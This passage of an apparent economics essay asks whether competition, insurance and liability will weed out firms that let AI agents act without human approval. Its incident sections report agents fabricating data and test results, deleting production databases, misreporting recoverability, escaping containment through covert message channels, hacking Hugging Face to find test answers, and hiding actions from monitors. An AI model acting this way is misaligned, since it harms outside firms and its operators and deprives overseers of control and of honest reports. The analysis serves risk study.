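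These policies have relatively low limits. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC, and Munich Re offers up to $50 million. A $50 million payout would have covered about a ninth of Knight Capital's loss. The largest AI developers want billions of dollars of cover and cannot buy it. Some have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to EconoFact.

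The terms can also be narrow. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some policies cover only models the customer has declared, used for their declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Excluding those systems could remove most of a policy's value for a firm that uses large language models.

Cyber insurers have mostly moved towards covering AI explicitly. After several AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had attacked other companies' systems, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mainly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI and were discussing exclusions in a few areas. But some cyber policies limit AI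 claims to a small part of the total cover, such as $500,000 out of $5 million in an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

Insurance is less certain to cover the firm that runs an agent than a firm the agent attacks. A victim's cyber policy usually covers unauthorized access, whether a person or a program gained it. If a firm's own agent destroys data using access the firm gave it, there may be no intruder and so no insured event. If the agent attacks someone else, the operator's cyber policy will not automatically cover the liability, and its professional liability policy will generally require some wrongful act by the operator itself, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). A firm's cover becomes less certain as it gives its agents more freedom to act.

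Payment can also depend on how the insurer counts events. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions that cost $50,000 each, and the policy pays up to $10 million after the customer covers the first $100,000 of each event. The insurer pays the full $10 million if the actions count as one event, but nothing if they count as separate events, because each loss is below $100,000.

Insurers may also struggle to reduce these risks with their usual methods. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber precaution would have helped in 329 of them. A password check, for example, can establish who is using a system, but not whether an agent's decision is good. The classification is her own, and public reports are a poor sample of all incidents, but the share is large enough to suggest that existing checklists will need more than small changes.

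### One large claim or thousands at once

Insurers worry more about many AI losses with the same cause than about the size of a single loss. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They cannot easily price the risk that one AI provider's mistake leads to thousands of claims from the firms using its model.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year, and will pay more than $130 million only about one year in several hundred. If instead a single model failure triggers every policy at once, also with a 1% chance per year, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the failure happens.

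To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $10 billion. Investors who put that money at risk will want a higher return than a safe investment pays. If they want five percentage points a year more, the premiums must come to about $570 million, compared with just over $100 million for independent claims. A large insurer could charge less by using the same capital to back its cover for hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year.

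Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the combinations on which insurers had taken a visible position, they offered cover for 53%, excluded 20%, and neither explicitly covered nor excluded the rest. These figures reflect what insurers say publicly, and their contracts may be less generous. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers when a widely used model fails. Some insurers have excluded such events from cyber policies.

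Capital costs of this kind would reverse the result for the exposed firm. If tail losses hit every exposed firm at once and investors want the same five points, full cover for the firm's own loss costs about 6.5 points a year instead of 1.96. Its growth would fall to about 1.5%, below the cautious firm's 5%, even if its disasters harmed nobody else. A properly priced premium would therefore favour caution most strongly when losses hit all exposed firms together, but that is also when insurers are least willing to offer cover. Unless the law or a customer requires such cover, an exposed firm can go without it and keep growing by 8% a year until the loss occurs.

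## The record of severe failures by autonomous AI agents

An insurer pricing a policy for autonomous AI operation would need to know the hazard and the share of a firm's capital that a tail loss would destroy. These are assumed to be 2% and 90% for the exposed firm, but nobody has a good estimate of either for real firms that let AI agents act without approval. Agents have deleted companies' databases and broken into other organizations' systems, but in the best-documented cases up to December 2026, no operator appears to have lost most of its capital.

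### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with it when the agent deleted his live database. As Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, the agent had received repeated instructions restricting changes, and had already made up data and test results. After the deletion, it wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin got his data back, so he mainly lost time. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Two months later, investors valued Replit at $3 billion.

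PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms, had a similar accident in late April 2026 while using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when some login details didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

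PocketOS's customers bore part of the loss. They had to reconstruct months of booking records by hand, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS's founder and its infrastructure provider, Railway, later said they had restored the data. Most of the public account comes from the founder, who also blamed the design of Railway's service and how it handled access.

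Neither case was a tail loss, but PocketOS might have lost most of its business if nobody had been able to restore the records. The size of such a loss depends on backups and permissions as well as on the agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online through a shared internal service, which they also used to leave one another messages. In July, they used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their test.

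About 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's account of California's later lawsuit (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five customer datasets (SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, 2026). OpenAI said the attack did not affect its own customers' data or its products. So an outside company bore much of the immediate harm, although the agents also gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. Neither company seems to have published a total cost.

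The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answers that OpenAI's grading program required, but they expected it to check their method too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198. This suggests the hazard depends on what a firm asks its agents to do. An agent that behaves well on ordinary work may take much greater risks on a task it cannot complete.

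OpenAI also missed chances to stop the attack. One of its teams noticed the messages and the unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant these were. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) gives a different version, in which OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

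### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. CTech dates the incidents back to April. Anthropic blamed badly configured tests. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said that its AI systems broke into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

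These cases may not reliably predict what will happen at ordinary firms. The developers were running unusually capable models on hacking problems, often with fewer safeguards than their customers get. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own assessment. In October 2026, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

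### What the incidents cost the developers

OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack and delayed its largest training runs. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

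Delaying a product may cost more than pausing training. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive for answers about the Hugging Face breach (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). A coalition of state attorneys general asked the company to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI also faced a private lawsuit, which it called meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

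California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes, return money that people lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be $200,000 per defendant, but it might count violations differently. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, which could far exceed that amount. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found.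 No court had yet ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case in November.

Better revenue data are available for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic published its accounts in October, before a planned sale of shares, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, which includes the two months after Anthropic disclosed its breaches. Growth had slowed, which he says was probably because of the quality of Anthropic's models and the time of year.

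Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Another report had put it at just over $40 billion in mid-August. The two reports may have measured different things, because that is a large increase for six weeks.

None of these figures measures how the incidents affected demand. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, or the publicity might have attracted customers who wanted more capable agents. Both companies also released new models in the same months.

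Anthropic could survive a large loss. Mowshowitz says it has $131 billion on hand, so a loss as large as the one Knight Capital suffered from faulty trading software would cost it about 0.3% of that. But Anthropic told investors that its models' autonomy could lead to unintended results, and cited the recent security incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also acknowledged that its insurance might be inadequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

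### Why counting incidents does not give a hazard

A hazard is the number of losses divided by the number of firm-years in which they could have happened. Neither number is known for autonomous AI operation. Many firms pay for AI models, but we can't tell from this whether a person approves each action, and nobody publishes a count of the firms that have stopped requiring approval.

The number of known losses depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more incidents, according to SGGP, citing NBC News. Outsiders found other incidents. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters in September that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

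Companies can also limit what outside reviewers examine. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, which asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The review therefore left out a separate breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to a later Fortune (2026) article. A small firm ruined by an agent has even less reason to publish a report, and may have no staff left to write one.

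The count also depends on how an incident is defined. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of news about AI. In *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), the monitor classified the escapes as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", on the grounds that no direct harm had yet occurred. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700.

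A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose the press reports that agents ruined five firms in one year.

| Firms using autonomous AI operation | Yearly hazard if the press reports every case | Yearly hazard if it reports one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| 200,000 | 0.0025% | 0.025% |

The same five reports are consistent with hazards that differ by a factor of 1,000. Given the exposed firm's returns and a 90% loss, the practice lowers long-run growth only if the hazard is above about 1.2%, so these reports are not enough to determine whether the practice was worth using.

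Better records would help only if the hazard stayed roughly constant, but developers replace their models every few months. A newer model may make fewer mistakes and still do more damage when it makes one, because it can get around more obstacles. A firm's own experience is also too short to help much. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, two years without a tail loss are consistent with a yearly hazard as high as 78%.

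### Typical and dependable performance

Researchers know much more about how often agents complete their tasks than about how often they fail severely. METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

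An AI agent's time horizon can be much longer at a 50% success rate than at 80%. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives a figure close to the second, stating that agents can reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tasks can measure.

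Most businesses would want to know about success rates much higher than 80%. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/H)ˢ),

where H is the 50% horizon and s describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give s = 0.58. The same curve would then put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data and should not be taken literally, since some failures reflect faults in the tasks themselves. But it shows how little a 50% horizon reveals about work that has to succeed almost every time.

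Neither horizon measures the risk of a catastrophic loss. METR counts a task as failed whether the agent gives a slightly wrong answer or destroys everything it can reach, and its test environments contain nothing valuable to destroy. Catastrophic losses also matter at much lower rates than the failures the horizons measure. If a firm's agents perform 100,000 tasks a year, one such loss in about five million tasks is enough to create a yearly hazard of 2%. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 15 million tasks without a loss, even if the tasks were independent.

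They probably aren't independent. Yan and colleagues examined whether an agent's earlier errors help to predict later ones. In a Hawkes process, the kind of model they used, every error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. Its simplest form is

rate at time t = μ + Σ a × exp(−b(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the normal rate, tᵢ are the times of past errors, a is the jump after each error and b is the speed at which the jump fades. Each error sets off a/b more on average, so a chain contains 1/(1 − a/b) errors. If a/b is 0.5, the average chain has two errors, and if it is 0.9, the average chain has ten.

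Yan and colleagues tested the model on 78 recorded coding sessions that they had not used to fit it. The sessions contained 52 errors. Including past errors improved the model's predictions, raising the likelihood by the equivalent of about 21% per error. A second dataset covered 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals. Of the 9,017 decisions in those runs, 270 (3%) were failures, and past failures again helped to predict new ones.

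Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and their error labels provisional, and two of them work for an insurance firm, Stoa. Their model holds the severity of each error fixed, so it covers how often errors occur, not how large a loss can get. Still, the Replit agent made up data before it deleted the database, and someone stepping in after the first error might have prevented the second. If errors cluster, a firm could avoid some severe losses by requiring human approval only after an agent has made an error.

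A firm also needs to know how agents compare with the employees they replace. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake, and the company permanently lost about six hours of its customers' data. A fair comparison would count severe losses per task for people and agents with the same access and the same backups. Reports of individual accidents don't give those rates, and success rates on test tasks are a poor substitute because they don't measure how much damage each failure does. An agent could fail less often than an employee and still do more serious damage, because it may work too fast for anyone to stop a harmful action.

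### Whether one failure could hit many firms

Many large companies depend on the same few AI developers. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Some may use its models only to draft text, so the figure does not show how many use autonomous agents.

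So far, the worst losses seem to have mostly affected one customer at a time. The PocketOS deletion required a particular agent, a login with too much access, and backups stored with the original data. Other firms used Claude Opus 4.6 that week without losing their databases. Firms that use the same model can share its weaknesses, but whether a weakness leads to a severe loss depends partly on how each firm has set up its systems.

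A faulty update to a popular model could cause losses for many of its users at once, and so could an attacker who found a trick that worked on every agent built on it. Shared software creates a similar danger. While testing its defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. Agents can also pass problems directly to one another. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately became part of a single failure because they shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals through messages left on an internal OpenAI service.

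Using models from several developers may offer less protection than it appears to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study measured wrong answers to test questions rather than failures that ruin firms, but it gives some reason to doubt that failures would affect only one developer's customers.

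In the earlier calculation, shared losses favoured the cautious firms only if a bad year hit more than about 68% of the exposed firms at once. A failure confined to one developer's model would reach that level only if the developer supplied more than two-thirds of those firms and almost none of them had limits or backups that stopped the damage.

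## Whether competition would select against autonomous AI operation

Competition will eliminate autonomous AI operation only if the resulting losses fall mainly on the firms that use it, and occur while firms that require human approval are still in business. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, and there are too few known incidents to settle the question.

### Why the practice might disappear

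The simplest reason to expect selection is that severe losses compound, so the exposed firm grows more slowly in the long run than the cautious one. AI agents may also make those losses happen sooner. If the hazard depends on how many tasks the agents perform, a firm that gives them ten times as much work raises a 2% annual hazard to about 18%, and faces in ten years the risk it would otherwise face in a century.

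The economist Robin Hanson expects competition and law to contain most AI harms. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he describes a future in which many organizations supply AIs of similar ability. A misbehaving AI costs its maker and customers money, so both have reason to monitor it and test it in unusual situations. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners, which usually do not threaten the rest of the world. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organization responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

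Hanson's argument is weakest in its premise that makers and customers mostly bear the losses from mistakes. That was true when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer. Customers also need some way to recognize a dangerous supplier. A couple of years without a severe failure is little evidence of safety, so they would have to ask who approves an agent's actions and what systems it can access. Large corporate buyers could do this fairly easily and write the answers into their contracts.

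Hanson has also argued that people keep large organizations under tolerable control, even though they are far more capable than any individual. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that future AIs will be much more intelligent than organizations, so the comparison may not hold.

Insurance and liability could also charge the exposed firm for its risks in advance, but many insurers are preparing to exclude AI losses.

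### Why it might spread

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to favor autonomous AI operation. They worry that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover by AI. They argue that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and much else. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. AI systems are also cheap to copy, and employing people involves taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI.

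This argument compares how people and AI systems generally perform, without accounting for rare severe failures. An agent that acts faster than a person can also do damage faster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models in September 2026 was such an interruption, but it lasted only 11 days.

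Kulveit and colleagues make the more worrying point that firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. Experienced supervisors may therefore become scarce and expensive. If this cut the cautious firm's growth from 5% to below 2.98%, the exposed firm would outgrow it even in the long run.

Selection can also act on AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI models meet all three conditions because developers offer different models, base new versions on old ones, and sell some more widely than others. Customers will favour agents that seem useful, including some that only appear to finish their work. They may also keep an agent because it is inconvenient to switch off. But developers can test for these traits and withdraw models that have them, which gives them some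 control over which systems spread.

Copying could spread the practice faster than failures remove it, since a firm may be able to stop requiring approval just by changing a setting. In the earlier copying model, 96% of firms remain exposed when the copying rate is 50% a year and the hazard is 2%. The practice would disappear only if 24 other firms gave it up in response to each closure. Many large firms would also survive a severe failure, as BP and Exxon did, and could then continue the practice.

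Precautions can also spread quickly, because a few developers supply most of the agents. When Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, its customers did not each have to learn from their own accident.

### Prices and shared risk

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices can discourage AI agents from misusing the resources their owners give them. In this model, each agent controls a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. It can use this for work that earns its firm a profit, or divert some to an unauthorized task, such as gaming a test, for a score that the owner does not value. The agent cares about both profit and score, and chooses the diverted amount b to maximize

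m × profit(A − b) + ψ × ln(1 + b/b₀).

Here m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, ψ is the weight the agent gives to its score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

Price changes discourage the agents from diverting capacity. If all of them divert more, firms get less useful work from AI and want fewer employees, so wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI work make each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work.

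But diversion also raises the chance of a loss shared by all firms. This chance is 1 − exp(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. As the chance rises, firms can expect to keep less profit, while the agent's score stays the same. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive, and agents divert more.

The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, agents may settle at diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. At 87%, an extra unit of useful capacity would earn about five times as much as at 3%, before any shared loss. But a shared loss, which destroys 99% of output in this example, is then almost certain. Firms can expect to keep only about 2% of their profits, compared with 86% when diversion is low, so agents continue to neglect useful work.

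In the one-industry version, firms usually invest too much in AI capacity because each ignores its effect on wages and on the shared risk. With two industries, expanding AI in one can make useful work in the other more valuable and reduce total diversion, so more investment is sometimes better.

This model is about whether competition improves the behaviour of agents that firms already use. It offers little evidence on which firms survive, because no firm in it closes or loses business to a more careful rival. It does include an obstacle to selection, since a shared loss hits every firm and a firm gets almost no protection from controlling its own agents.

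There are no good data on how much capacity real agents divert, so Pinter asked four AI models for estimates and collected 12 responses. The responses' central values imply that agents divert 1–7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a shared loss is 0.1–1.3%, and that only one outcome is possible. But two of the models' 36 scenarios imply chances of about 68% and 83%. These numbers are weak evidence about real firms, because AI models guessed them and the low diversion was largely an assumption of the exercise.

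### When checking is worth the cost

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result is falling much more slowly because it depends on human time. As the gap widens, firms profit from using unchecked work. They keep the gains, while other people bear much of the risk.

How much a firm checks therefore depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for, as with the inspection in Shavell's analysis. If a check costs $20 and prevents $100 of harm on average, the check is profitable only if the firm would pay for more than a fifth of the harm. If the firm would pay for less than that and checks anyway, it has higher costs than rivals that don't, which puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

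Catalini and colleagues call for liability rules that make firms bear these rare losses. They warn that using one AI to check another can create false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. They also expect trusted results to become a competitive advantage, and firms to sell guarantees with their work. Such guarantees could favour careful firms, but only if customers will pay for them and the firms have enough capital to honour them.

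A firm can also vary how much it checks. Yan and colleagues model a manager who can switch a project between autonomous operation and human direction as errors occur. They assume that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another, and they include the costs of supervision and of each handover.

A simplified example shows when it is worthwhile for a person to take over from an agent. Suppose the agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error costs $200. After an error, the rate jumps to 1.1 an hour, then falls to 0.1 + exp(−2t) after t hours. Human direction costs an extra $60 an hour and halves the error rate, so it saves money when the rate is above 0.6 an hour. A person should therefore take over for about 21 minutes after an error and then return control to the agent. Handover costs would make taking over less worthwhile, and preventing chains of errors would make it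 more worthwhile.

In simulations by Yan and colleagues, permanent human direction produced the best and steadiest results at the highest cost, while permanent autonomy produced the worst and least steady results at the lowest cost. A learned rule for switching between the two scored better overall than either. A firm that used such a rule might outcompete both the exposed firm and one that checks everything. But the model assumes that supervisors notice errors promptly. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a database in nine seconds, too quickly for a person to take over.

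### Three scenarios

Suppose the cautious firm requires human approval and grows by 5% a year, while the exposed firm uses autonomous AI operation. Each severe failure does harm equal to 90% of the exposed firm's capital. The firm pays part of this, and outsiders bear the rest. The following numbers are invented, and the firms start at equal size in each scenario.

| | A: The operator pays | B: Outsiders pay | C: Rapid growth |
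|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed firm's growth in an ordinary year | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Yearly hazard | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of the harm it pays | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Its long-run growth rate | 3.0% | 6.2% | −2.9% |
| Firm with faster long-run growth | Cautious | Exposed | Cautious |
| The answer flips if | It pays less than 82% | It pays more than 43% | The hazard is below 6.9% |

In Scenario A, which uses the exposed firm's original numbers, competition favours caution in the long run. This result is fragile, because it reverses if the hazard is below about 1.2% or if the exposed firm grows by more than about 10.2% in ordinary years. The second condition requires a growth advantage of a little over five percentage points, compared with three in the table.

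In scenario B, severe failures are two and a half times as frequent, yet the exposed firm outgrows its rival because it pays for only a quarter of the harm. If it paid for all of the harm, its mean return would be 3.1%, below the cautious firm's 5%. Competition therefore favours a practice whose costs exceed its benefits on average.

In Scenario C, the outcome depends on how long the cautious firm can stay in business. The exposed firm shrinks in the long run, but it has a 25% chance of growing tenfold relative to its rival before its first severe failure. If several such firms have independent losses, the chance that at least one does this is 58% with three firms and 94% with ten. If all their failures happen at once, the chance stays at 25%. A cautious firm that cannot recover from being overtaken may therefore disappear, even though each of its rivals will probably fail before getting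 that far ahead.

Scenario B seems closest to the known incidents in one respect, because outsiders bore much of the harm when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But no well-documented failure has done harm close to 90% of a large operator's capital. The growth advantage of firms that stop requiring approval is also unknown, and whether competition would select against autonomous operation depends on that advantage as much as on the hazard.

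### When supervised work also fails

The scenarios assume that the cautious firm never suffers a tail loss, which overstates how safe human supervision is. A GitLab engineer deleted a live database with no AI involved, and Yan and colleagues note that errors can enter human-directed work through an AI's suggestions.

If the cautious firm also risks losing 90% of its capital, it still outgrows the exposed firm in scenario A as long as its hazard is below about 0.83% a year, compared with the exposed firm's 2%. Human approval must therefore prevent about three in five severe losses to justify the slower growth. A supervisor who understands the work and reads each request may well prevent that many, but one who approves hundreds of requests a day without reading them probably won't, leaving the firm paying for supervision that provides little protection.

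If agents make fewer severe mistakes than the employees they replace, competition could favour autonomous operation for good reasons.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

A firm can also let its agents act freely within limits. It might give them a copy of a database instead of the original, cap their spending, or keep backups out of their reach. Yan and colleagues describe such permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence, and supervision as a way to handle the remaining risks.

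Srivastava and Sah separate the average loss from a decision into three parts:

average loss = chance of a failure × chance that it does harm × average size of the harm.

A better model makes failures less likely. A person who can stop the agent makes a failure less likely to do harm, and permissions can limit the size of the harm. In an example based on Knight Capital, stronger oversight cuts the average loss to about $74 million, compared with the $440 million the firm actually lost. The $74 million figure depends on assumed probabilities, so it illustrates the method rather than estimating what oversight would have achieved.

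Reducing the size of a loss is especially valuable when a firm reinvests its capital. If the exposed firm's hazard falls from 2% to 1%, its long-run growth rises from 2.98% to 5.46%. If the loss falls from 90% to 45% instead, the average yearly loss falls by the same amount, but long-run growth rises to 6.55%.

Suppose limiting its agents' permissions slows the exposed firm's growth in ordinary years from 8% to 7%, but caps a severe loss at 30% of its capital. Its long-run growth is then about 6.1%, higher than that of either original firm. The restricted firm still outgrows the cautious one as long as a severe failure destroys less than about 58% of its capital. An unrestricted rival would need almost 250 years without a severe loss to grow tenfold relative to the restricted firm, and the chance of avoiding one for that long is less than 1%. Competition may therefore eliminate agents' unlimited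 access but not autonomous operation.

This requires limits that work in practice. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, but they got onto it. A limit that stops an accidental deletion may not stop a capable agent looking for a way around it.

Permissions that protect the firm may also do little to protect anyone else. A firm that pays for its own lost data but not for damage to other companies has good reason to secure its database but much less reason to restrict what its agents do on the internet.

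### When there is no second attempt

Selection works through repeated failures. If the first severe failure does irreversible harm to society, careful firms may have no later chance to benefit.

Ordinary liability also stops working at this scale, because even the largest company could not pay the damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

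One answer is to charge heavily for smaller failures that resemble the feared one. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson considers an AI that improves itself rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He thinks this is less likely than some researchers do, but expects many near misses for every disaster of this kind. His proposed damages are

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ,

where H is the actual harm, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring and resistance to the owner's control. If M is $1 million and F is 3, a failure that does $2 million in harm costs its owner $3 million with no warning signs and $81 million with three.

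Hanson would hold owners liable even if they had been careful, and would require insurance where the damages might exceed their wealth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes the extreme scenario much more seriously than Hanson does, wrote that he could see this helping if governments enforced it worldwide. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) similarly recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers cannot cover.

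These rules could give careful firms an advantage before a catastrophe, provided near misses occur first and somebody reports them. But a dangerous system that successfully hides its behaviour may produce no near misses.

Even a very small risk per firm matters when many firms carry it. Suppose 10,000 firms use autonomous AI operation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing irreversible harm to everyone. Each firm has a 99.995% chance of going 50 years without causing it, so its own record will almost certainly look safe. But the chance that at least one firm causes it in that time is about 39%. A firm that refuses to use autonomous operation would be harmed too, so its caution gives it no competitive advantage.
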